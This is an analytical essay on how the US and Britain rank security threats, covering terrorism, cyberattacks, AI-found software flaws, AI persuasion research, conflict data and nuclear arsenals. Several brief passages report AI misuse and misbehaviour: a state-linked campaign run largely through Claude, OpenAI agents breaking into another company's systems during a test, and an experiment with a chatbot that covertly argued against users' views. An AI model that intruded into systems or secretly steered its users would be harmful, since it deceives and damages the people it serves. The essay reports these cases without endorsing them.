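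The reporter David Ensor recalled on CNN (2002) that none of the senators at the hearing had asked about terrorism and that they had all wanted to talk about China. When the committee met again in February 2002, an opening speaker read out Tenet's old warning, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2002). Tenet repeated the warning in that year's statement, *Converging Dangers in a Post 9/11 World*, and said that it remained true. Terrorism therefore ranked first both before and after the attacks, though how much the government did about it changed.

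The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found the same gap inside the agencies. In December 1998 Tenet had written to senior officials that they were at war with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no people or resources spared, but the memo had little effect. The FBI had made counterterrorism a top priority in a 1998 plan, but in 2000 it still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on counterterrorism. The Commission's 2004 report plausibly attributes this to the bureau's practice of judging agents largely by arrests and prosecutions. A long terrorism investigation might never produce either, so ambitious agents had good reason to prefer drug cases.

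The change of government in January 2001 slowed policy toward al-Qaeda. The new Bush administration began a review of that policy, and its cabinet-level national security officials did not hold their first meeting on the subject until September 4.

Tenet later told the Commission that the government "did not discover terrorism suddenly" on September 11, and that the intelligence agencies, including the FBI, had been fully engaged for years. He was defending his own record, but the 2001 statement supports him on how terrorism was ranked. The Commission's findings on money and staff make it hard to accept that the government as a whole was "fully engaged."

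This case shows that a government can rank a threat correctly and still fail to turn that ranking into agents, meetings and decisions. It is sometimes used to argue that governments should take warnings about new technology more seriously, but al-Qaeda was an existing enemy that had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a warship in 2000, and experts had already warned about it. A government could rank AI first in every report and fail in the same way, or leave AI on page 12 and still spend heavily on it. The 2001 list also looks better in hindsight, because people remember the warning that came true and forget the others that did not.

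### What else moves a threat

The attacks of 2001 changed budgets and laws much more than they changed the order of topics in threat assessments. Other shocks did appear on the list. Dennis Blair, President Obama's first director of national intelligence, opened the 2009 assessment with the financial crisis, which had grown far worse within a few months. But new administrations rearranged the list in 2009, 2021 and 2025, so it's hard to tell how much of the 2009 change came from the crisis and how much from the new administration. In 2025 the change of president seems to better explain the prominence of cartels, since they had been smuggling fentanyl for years and overdose deaths were already falling.

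The influence of bureaucratic interests is harder to demonstrate. The US armed forces set up a Cyber Command in 2010, and its leaders had an obvious interest in Congress hearing about cyber threats first. But agencies ask for money whether or not the threats they handle are growing, so the motive alone does not show that the threat was inflated. Every new office set up to deal with AI will face the same suspicion. Governments can also underrate a real danger when the agency responsible for it has too little influence to draw attention to it.

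Leaders tend to ask about subjects they already follow. Analysts then write more about those subjects, and the extra reports make them look more important, which prompts more questions. In early 2001, this pattern drew attention toward China and away from al-Qaeda. If it is now drawing attention toward AI, the number of pages about AI in official documents will grow faster than the evidence that AI is a threat.

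### Strategies and task forces

A national security strategy is supposed to choose among the dangers that a threat assessment describes. The 2025 National Security Strategy calls border security the primary element of national security, which explains much of the order of the threat assessment that followed. It treats AI mainly as an advantage to be won. In a passage quoted in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the 2025 strategy says that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should "drive the world forward".

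The science and technology strategy, published in August 2026, goes further into what could go wrong. Its list of ways to protect the homeland from serious harm is largely familiar: secure borders, nuclear deterrence, missile defense, protection against cyberattacks and spying, and defenses against biological weapons. The list doesn't include AI, but a later chapter says the country must guard against the possibility that "still-nascent technologies will lead to new strategic threats". It names AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and adds that approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence (usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) could bring fundamentally new threats as well as opportunities.

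This is probably the clearest official American statement of the case for prioritizing emerging technology. The White House concedes that the implications and timelines are uncertain, and treats that uncertainty as a reason to act. It rules out halting progress and wants the United States to lead in these fields, so that a breakthrough is less likely to catch the country by surprise.

Leading would help if the danger is that China builds something first, but much less if the danger is a system that its own makers cannot control, because the leader would be the first to face it. If two countries both follow this strategy, they have the race that Gubrud worried about. The strategy does mention mutual restraint, with the bans on biological weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in outer space as precedents, and calls for continuing assessments of where restraint would serve American interests.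 It does not say whether AI might be such a case.

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The task force's members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Trump said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests, so its job is not only to study danger.

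The task force adopted a charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to finish its work. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force's first decision was to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The first two areas mostly concern existing kinds of attack with AI added. The third comes closest to the fear of losing control of advanced AI, though it could equally end up covering who is liable when a product fails.

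In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, welcomed the task force and argued that the United States should lead in identifying new AI threats. Clayton presents the yearly threat assessment and now also runs the government's main effort on AI, which gives him some unusual influence over how the government ranks threats. His dual role could bring technical evidence into the next assessment much faster. It could also make it awkward for the agencies to conclude that AI is a smaller problem than the president's task force suggests, or a larger one than is good for American leadership.

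### Britain's scores

Britain, unlike the American agencies, gives its risks numerical scores. Officials prepare a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", such as a particular kind of terrorist attack or a severe pandemic, score its likelihood and impact from one to five, and plot the results on a grid. In the 2023 register, the lowest likelihood score means a chance of less than 0.2 percent and the highest means more than 25 percent. These likelihoods cover two years for deliberate attacks and five years for accidents and natural hazards.

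The grid lets critics dispute specific government judgments, which a table of contents does not. For example, a critic can say that the likelihood of a cyberattack on the electricity network should be a three instead of a two, and ask what evidence supports the lower score. The scores have their own problems, especially for very large and very rare disasters. Britain also doesn't have to rank every threat separately. Its 2010 National Security Strategy put terrorism, cyberattacks, major accidents or natural hazards, and a military crisis between states together in the top tier.

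Politics and shocks still affect how governments rank threats. Ministers decide what to do about the risk scores, and the British government's June 2025 strategy reflects the war in Ukraine more than any scoring exercise. In it, the government told the country to prepare for a possible direct threat to its own territory, perhaps in wartime.

The method is hard to apply to AI as a whole because each scenario has to be a definite event with a beginning. The 2023 register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, one that builds slowly and can make sudden emergencies more likely or worse, so it did not place AI on the grid. In 2025 the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks that includes AI. British officials could already score an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network, but to score the loss of control of a superintelligent system, they would first have to agree on what the event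 is and then estimate the probability of it happening within a couple of years.

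## Did cyber threats justify their place above terrorism?

Cyber was the first information technology that American intelligence chiefs listed above terrorism, and it rose quickly. The political scientist Amy Zegart pointed out in Lawfare's *Additional Thoughts on the DNI's Annual Threat Assessment* (2015) that the 2007 assessment had not mentioned cyber. The 2009 assessment listed it near the end, just behind drug trafficking in West Africa. Cyber is a better test than nanotechnology because the technology exists and people have been attacking each other with it for years.

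Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary, gave the best-known warning in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, an October 2012 speech to business leaders. He argued that a cyberattack by a state or by violent extremists could be as destructive as the attacks of September 11. Attackers might derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate city water or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor". People who quote the phrase usually leave out the physical attack, although it could account for much of the damage.

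Panetta's actual examples were much milder. Attackers had slowed or blocked the websites of some large American banks, and a virus called Shamoon had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Panetta was also asking Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, which gave him a reason to choose a dramatic comparison. (Congress did not pass it.)

Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, had already published the main reply. He argued that an act of war must be violent, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and serve a political purpose. He found no cyberattack that met all three conditions, and classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all much older than computers. "There was no and there is no Pearl Harbor of cyberwar," he wrote, as quoted by The Wilson Quarterly (2012).

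John Stone, a colleague of Rid's, disagreed about the definition, arguing in *Cyber War Will Take Place* that force can break things without killing anyone and still count as war. The question later arose in an insurance dispute. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from a 2017 cyberattack, and its insurers cited a clause that excluded warlike acts. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the clause did not apply.

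For ranking threats, though, the damage matters more than the definition. Sabotage can do more damage than a small war. Rid never claimed cyber threats were minor, and in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, the book version of his argument, he expected non-violent confrontation to "rival or even replace violence" in some cases.

### Sabotage and its limits

Stuxnet, the most famous act of cyber sabotage, was aimed at nuclear proliferation. The computer worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. Iran replaced them, and the plant's output kept rising. In June 2025, Israel and the United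 States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, including Natanz.

Stuxnet proved that code can wreck machinery, which sceptics had doubted, but it was hard to do. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of one particular plant, and Rid thought the work had probably been very expensive. Few terrorist groups could have done anything similar.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a larger test, because a leading cyber power was fighting a full-scale war. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. The attack also cut remote access to roughly 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. But Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate, and the invasion stalled.

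Attacks on Ukraine's power grid offer the clearest comparison between cyber and conventional weapons. In December 2015 hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers for a few hours. From October 2022 Russian missiles and drones repeatedly left millions without power, and crews needed months to replace some of the equipment. A country already at war that has missiles doesn't gain much by hacking a substation.

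But Ukraine's experience does not prove that cyberattacks are weak. Its engineers had dealt with Russian hackers for eight years, foreign companies helped defend its networks, and the government moved important data abroad. Russia may also have held back because it expected to control the country within days. In December 2023, an attack on Ukraine's largest mobile operator cut off some 24 million subscribers, many of them for days, which is about as close as any cyberattack has come to the paralysis Panetta described.

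Iran had even less success. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged that during the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks and to launch its own in response. But in March 2026, a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company. That would be more than six times as many as Shamoon ruined, though the figure comes from the attackers.

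### Deaths and money

Almost nobody has died from a cyberattack in the way Panetta feared. Most of the deaths that researchers can trace come from ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organization's computers and demand payment. When a hospital loses its systems, staff have to divert ambulances and wait for test results. Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, between 2016 and 2021. The estimate is indirect because it compares death rates at hospitals under attack with those elsewhere.

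In Orlando in 2016, a single gunman killed 49 people in one night. The Global Terrorism Index counted more than 7,500 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2024. Terrorism is far deadlier than ransomware, even if the true number of ransomware deaths is several times the Minnesota estimate.

Cyber threats look much worse when measured by financial damage. The American and British governments attributed NotPetya, the attack that hit Merck, to Russian military intelligence. The attackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that the September 11 attacks cost New York City $33 billion to $36 billion in lost earnings, property damage and cleanup by the middle of 2002. NotPetya therefore did more than a quarter as much financial damage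 as the worst terrorist attack in history did to the city, with no confirmed deaths.

Ransomware adds to this every year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid over $1 billion in 2023, but ransoms are a small part of the cost. Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, paid a $22 million ransom in 2024, and the attack cost its parent company about $3 billion that year. In Britain, a 2025 attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks and cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Jarvis (2026) said in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026* that the government's cybersecurity center had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, more than double the previous year's number.

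These comparisons leave out what governments spent on prevention. Terrorism might have killed far more people without the huge counterterrorism effort after 2001, so the limited harm it has done since then may be partly a result of ranking it first. Prevention could also help explain why no "cyber Pearl Harbor" has happened. Nobody can measure either effect well, but a consistent comparison would allow for both.

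### Secrets and footholds

Cyber threats easily outrank terrorism on espionage, because terrorists seldom steal state secrets. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken records on about 22 million people, more than a human spy could have carried out of a building on paper. The records included the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relatives and foreign friends. Officials blamed China for the theft.

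Cyber threats are more usefully compared with older kinds of spying than with terrorism. A ranking that lists "cyber" and "China" separately will count theft by Chinese hackers twice. North Korea presents a similar problem because its hacking helps pay for its missiles. American agencies estimate that its cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year for its weapons programs.

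The last measure is harder to apply because the harm hasn't happened. In February 2024 American agencies announced that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. Many of these systems held little worth stealing, and the agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt them in a crisis, for example if the United States came to Taiwan's defense. In March 2026 they reported that China and Russia were both still "pre-positioning", their term for preparing such footholds.

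A foothold, like an arsenal, gives its owner leverage without being used. But defenders can remove a foothold once they find it, while a missile in a silo still works after the enemy has counted it. China also can't rehearse an attack on an American water system, so its leaders can't be sure what would happen. These limits probably make footholds less valuable than they sound, though defenders can't be sure they have found them all.

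Up to about 2024, events supported ranking cyber threats above terrorism for the money and secrets lost to them, but not for the deaths they caused. Whether events also supported that ranking for the leverage cyber threats provide depends mostly on how likely a war with China is, which is a question about a conventional threat. The agencies were right to move cyber threats up from below West African drug trafficking, but in public Panetta used the weakest argument available, a mass-casualty attack that has not yet happened.

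### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Rid argued in part that serious attacks need rare skill and a lot of money. AI has weakened that argument. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. Only a few break-ins succeeded. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, with no outside attacker involved.

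The same abilities help defenders, who can look for flaws in their own software before attackers do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used one model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in about a month. Finding flaws used to be the slow part of the work, but now it is slower to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the people responsible and get a fix installed.

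The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on Schneier on Security, that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that its model was better than others at finding flaws. If he is right about that, Anthropic's achievement is less special, but the danger is greater because attackers could find the same flaws with a different model.

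The largest public case so far involved PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of the world's websites. On October 21, 2026, developers released fixes for two critical flaws that AI agents had helped uncover. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) described governments and companies working through the night, and the FBI advised operators to take down any sites they could not update immediately. OpenAI, which had led the repair effort for two months, said AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker did. Without AI, criminals might have found them first. Japan's government had received no reports of damage.

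But a security audit had already found one of them in 2024, Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Work on it stalled for months because PHP's small security team could not agree on a repair that wouldn't break other software, and nobody then knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. AI's main contribution in that case was to make the problem look urgent.

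How quickly organizations install fixes probably determines whether attackers or defenders gain more. A large bank can update in a night, but a small water company may take months, and each published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repaired. Justin Cappos of New York University thinks AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them (quoted in Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). A steady supply of repairs could eventually make old software much safer than it has ever been, but the years before then look more dangerous.

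### The November 2026 outages

Urgent repairs can cause failures. On November 11, 2026, Microsoft's email and office software failed around the world. Two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on November 16. On November 17 Apple and the hotel company Marriott reported problems, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network that carries classified messages.

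Many people online suspected an attack. The Trump administration and the companies said there was no evidence of an attack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer and said AI had not caused its outage. JPMorgan blamed a software bug.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that after the PHP alert, some NSA systems had failed to restart once staff patched them. *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (Cooper, 2026) reports that a few days later he attributed the outages largely to the rush to stay ahead of hackers armed with AI. That explanation fits the NSA well enough, though the agency itself mentioned only scheduled maintenance. It doesn't fit Microsoft's case well, because the company began installing its fix months before the PHP alert.

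That month, someone broke into an unclassified CIA system for collecting public information, a real attack that officials did not count among the outages. The FBI was also investigating an apparent hack of a national police database. Neither caused nearly as much disruption as the aviation fault, which came closest to paralyzing the country and, as far as anyone knows, had no enemy behind it. This makes it hard to justify ranking threats by adversary. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had already crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024. Spending on backup systems would help against both accidents and attacks.

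### Influence operations

Information technology can also be used to manipulate public opinion, which Rid would class as subversion. American intelligence officials warned Congress about AI-made disinformation in 2024 but hardly mentioned it in 2026. Politics may explain the change, but the danger may also have been overstated.

AI can persuade people who agree to talk with it. In experiments covering 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026). It was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to charity. The researchers traced the advantage to the amount of information AI could produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

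Participants in such studies have to sit through the argument, however. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion on people who didn't have to. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

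The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a margin of error from -1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason was that 40 percent of the covert group never encountered the argument. The researchers had picked the topic because it touches on jobs and money, and they added economic news and suggested questions when too few people were hearing the argument. This explains only part of the gap, because a passing remark is also a weak way to change someone's mind. If the covert chatbot had no effect on people who never heard its argument, the effect on the rest was about 0.034 / 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the open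 conversation's effect.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment about social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations shrank to 0.101 after three weeks. A similar decline would still leave the open conversation well ahead.

Tadepalli (2026) argues more generally in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026) suggests, more cautiously, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that real influence may be harder to achieve. The covert experiment supports both on one danger, a company secretly steering its users. It doesn't test fake videos or large numbers of false accounts, which are closer to what the officials had in mind in 2024. It also came out eight months after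 the 2026 threat assessment, so it can't be the reason the agencies dropped the subject.

An influence operation can also do harm without changing average opinion. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok, although nobody had shown how many votes the campaign changed. Terrorist propaganda can do harm even if it persuades far fewer people. The 2026 assessment does cover that kind of influence. The agencies wrote that Islamist groups, now less able to organize large attacks, had turned to online messages meant to inspire people already living in the West. One such person, using tactics that ISIS had promoted, killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025.

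## Have terrorism and nuclear proliferation faded as concerns?

Terrorism now kills about half as many people worldwide as it did in 2015, but most of the laws, agencies and budgets that governments created to fight it are still in place. The danger from nuclear weapons, by contrast, is growing. Governments are spending heavily on them, and the agreements that used to limit them are lapsing. War between states, which had become rare, has also returned.

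### Deaths from terrorism

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counted 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, 28 percent fewer than in 2024 and the lowest total in its data, which go back to 2007. The peak was 10,882, in 2015. The totals depend heavily on the database used. An earlier edition of the index, which used a different database, counted 32,685 deaths in 2014, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the totals themselves.

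Some of the decline is less encouraging than it looks. Since 2007, terrorism deaths have fallen by 99 percent in Iraq and by 95 percent in Afghanistan. In Iraq, ISIS rose and then lost its territory. In Afghanistan, the Taliban, who had carried out many of the attacks, won the war in 2021 and became the government. Terrorism counts generally exclude acts by governments, so the figures can improve when an armed group wins.

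Jihadist groups in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, probably got stronger in 2025 even though fewer people died. The region's share of the world's terrorism deaths rose from under 1 percent in 2007 to more than half in 2025. Burkina Faso recorded 686 fewer deaths in 2025 than the year before, nearly a third of the global decline. But the Institute for Economics & Peace thinks jihadists in the region are attacking civilians less often because they want the support of people in territory they recently captured. They have also begun blockading major cities.

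Only 1 percent of terrorism deaths in 2025 happened outside countries in conflict. The global total therefore mostly follows civil wars and is a poor measure of the danger to people in Western countries. Deaths there rose from 15 to 57, and the 28 in the United States were the most since 2019. These numbers are so small that one or two attackers can reverse a trend. The shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia, which killed 15 people, and the New Orleans attack together account for about half of the Western total.

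The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that al-Qaeda has between 15,000 and 28,000 members and ISIS between 12,000 and 18,000. Both have grown in the last five years, mainly in African wars, though it considers them much weaker than at their peaks. Membership is a poor guide to the danger they pose far from home, because most of today's members are fighting over local territory and only nineteen hijackers carried out the September 11 attacks.

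The agencies consider a lone attacker the most likely danger inside the United States, and the Institute's figures are consistent with that. Lone attackers carried out 93 percent of fatal attacks in the West over the last five years, and they were three times as likely to succeed as groups. Police have fewer messages to intercept when someone plots alone, and no accomplice to recruit as an informer, but lone attackers seldom have the skill or help to carry out an attack on the scale of September 11. Minors and other young people accounted for 42 percent of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025. The security services stopped 97 percent of plots that involved a minor, compared with 68 percent of plots that involved only adults.

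Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) reports that analysts writing for the 25th anniversary of September 11 mostly agreed that the global jihadi movement has fractured and could not repeat such a sophisticated operation. They also argued that new technology has made today's terrorist threats equally dangerous. Experts writing in Foreign Policy recalled the "failure of imagination" that the 9/11 Commission had blamed, and others at the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the response to drones lags significantly behind the threat.

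Some evidence supports the warning about drones. Colombian armed groups, copying methods from Ukraine, carried out 77 drone attacks in 2024 and 2025. "Equally dangerous" is harder to defend, because September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people, about a hundred times as many as terrorists killed in the United States in 2025. The analysts may still be right about the next attack, but their claim is a forecast and needs the same scrutiny as forecasts about superintelligence.

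### Did the threat shrink, or is someone holding it down?

Whether a government can safely spend less on counterterrorism depends on why the threat shrank. Some groups end for good, as ETA did. It killed more than 800 people in its campaign for an independent Basque state, then dissolved itself in 2018 after arrests had crippled it and most of its sympathizers had turned against violence. Spain has not had to keep fighting it. Al-Qaeda and ISIS are weaker because they have lost capability, but they still want to attack the United States and could rebuild.

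The American agencies mostly credit their own side. They say military operations took ISIS's territory and killed or captured many of al-Qaeda's leaders and planners, while border controls and better screening made it harder to send attackers abroad. This is plausible, but the agencies are judging work they helped to do. ISIS also damaged itself by making enemies of nearly every government and rival group in the region.

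The best evidence comes from places where counterterrorism pressure stopped. By 2010 American and Iraqi forces had killed or captured most of the leaders of ISIS's predecessor in Iraq, but the group survived. The last American combat troops left in December 2011, and in June 2014 the group seized Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. The withdrawal was one cause of the group's recovery. Syria's civil war had also given it a base next door, and Iraq's government had alienated many Sunni Muslims.

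A second test began in northeastern Syria in early 2026, when the Kurdish-led forces guarding captured ISIS members collapsed and US troops withdrew. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that more than 20,000 people escaped from camps and prisons for ISIS fighters and their families. The agencies count only several hundred ISIS detainees among those who escaped or were released, along with thousands of women and children linked to the group. They expect ISIS to try to recruit from both. If ISIS has become much stronger in Syria by around 2028, that would be good evidence that outside pressure had been keeping it weak.

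The Institute does not expect the global decline to last. It says the fall in 2025 may prove "a temporary reprieve" for many countries, citing the Syrian escapes, the war with Iran and the open conflict that broke out between Pakistan and Afghanistan in February 2026.

### Agencies, money and legal powers

Official attention moved away from terrorism before the latest fall in deaths. The Pentagon's 2018 defense strategy stated that competition between states, "not terrorism", was now the primary concern of US national security. Budgets shifted more slowly. A study group at the Stimson Center, a Washington research organization, calculated that year that the United States had spent $2.8 trillion on counterterrorism from 2002 through 2017. Spending peaked at $260 billion in 2008 and was still $175 billion in 2017, about eleven times its 2001 level.

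Those figures include the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria, so the total has presumably fallen a good deal since American troops left Afghanistan in 2021. Domestic spending has been steadier. The Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created in November 2001 and which screens airline passengers, still costs more than $10 billion a year.

Other agencies changed their work without changing their names. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in response to September 11. In July 2025 it gave the department about $165 billion in extra funding over several years, mostly for immigration enforcement and the border. NBC News reported that the FBI also moved some counterterrorism agents to immigration cases that year, then sent them back after the United States bombed Iran in June. These reassignments changed how many people were looking for terrorists in a given month,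 but a budget table would have shown little of the change.

The main U.S. legal power to use force against terrorists has hardly changed. In September 2001 Congress authorized the president to use force against those who had planned or aided the 9/11 attacks and anyone who had sheltered them. The law has no end date and names no group. Since 2014 presidents have relied on it to fight ISIS, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch but later became al-Qaeda's rival. In December 2025 Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq but left the 2001 law alone. Some domestic powers did lapse, including the Patriot Act's broad authority to collect business records, which Congress let expire in March 2020.

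The Trump administration has extended terrorism law to criminal groups. In February 2025 the State Department designated eight Latin American groups, including the Sinaloa cartel, as foreign terrorist organizations. Designation lets the government freeze a group's assets and prosecute people who fund or otherwise support it. It does not authorize military force, and the 2001 law does not cover the cartels because they had nothing to do with September 11.

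In September 2025, the US military began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs for groups designated as terrorist organizations. The attacks had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. The administration argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels, but many legal scholars rejected that claim.

If officials count operations against cartels as counterterrorism, the effort could keep growing even if al-Qaeda and ISIS vanished, so the amount of counterterrorism is a poor measure of the danger from those groups. People could cite the same budget as evidence that governments still focus too much on terrorism or that they are neglecting it.

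### The return of war between states

Sweden's Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2025 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026), up from 61 in 2024, the previous high since the Second World War. Eight of the 65 were between states, also a record, compared with two in 2023. The list from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) includes Russia's war against Ukraine, fighting between India and Pakistan, clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, and several confrontations involving Israel and Iran.

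These counts make the change look somewhat larger than it is. The Uppsala researchers count a conflict once it has caused 25 battle-related deaths in a year, so a few days of border shelling can count the same as the war in Ukraine. One country can also have several conflicts at once. Rustad (2026) found in *Conflict trends* that the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries. And the world has far more states than it did in 1946, when the series begins.

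Deaths are a better measure, and they also show a serious deterioration. Uppsala recorded at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, about 62 percent of the world's battle-related deaths. That implies roughly 153,000 battle-related deaths in all, or 27 times the number from terrorism. Armed groups and governments killed another 76,500 people in one-sided attacks on civilians, above all in Sudan. (Some killings probably appear in both the terrorism and the conflict databases, so the comparison is rough.)

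The most dangerous possible war, between the United States and China over Taiwan, does not seem imminent. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for taking control of the island. Chinese officials recognize that an invasion would be extremely hard and could easily fail, especially if the United States intervened. The agencies still warned that competition between major powers raises the risk of conflict, and that many smaller powers are becoming much more willing to use force.

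### Nuclear arsenals without limits

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), which summarizes the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The total had been about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. It fell mainly because the Cold War ended, and Russia and the United States then dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again in the coming years, because dismantling is slowing while deployment speeds up.

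China has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country. By about 2030 it could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States, though even 1,000 warheads would be about a quarter of either country's stockpile. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said that France would stop publishing its size.

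New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the kind that can reach the other's homeland. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its data exchanges in 2023, although American agencies believed it was still keeping to the numerical limits. With those limits gone, both countries can now load more warheads onto missiles they already have, which is much quicker than building new missiles.

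President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing New START's limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August, and formal negotiations had not begun by December.

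World leaders are at least paying attention to nuclear proliferation. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set out no steps toward limits. Xi did leave out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, which might matter if talks follow. But the editorial notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

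American agencies project that more than 16,000 missiles will be able to strike the United States by 2035. The total covers both nuclear and conventional missiles, and most of it probably does not represent nuclear expansion. A chart that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency published in May 2025, while the administration was promoting its Golden Dome missile defense, has almost the same totals and breaks them down by type.

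That chart projects that by 2035 China and Russia will have about 10,000 low-flying cruise missiles for striking targets on land and about 5,000 hypersonic and similar weapons, which are fast and can maneuver. Many of these would carry conventional explosives. The long-range ballistic missiles usually associated with nuclear war, including those on submarines, rise only from about 1,000 to about 1,500, though that is still a 50% increase. An enemy's radar operators may also be unable to tell whether a missile is carrying a nuclear or conventional warhead.

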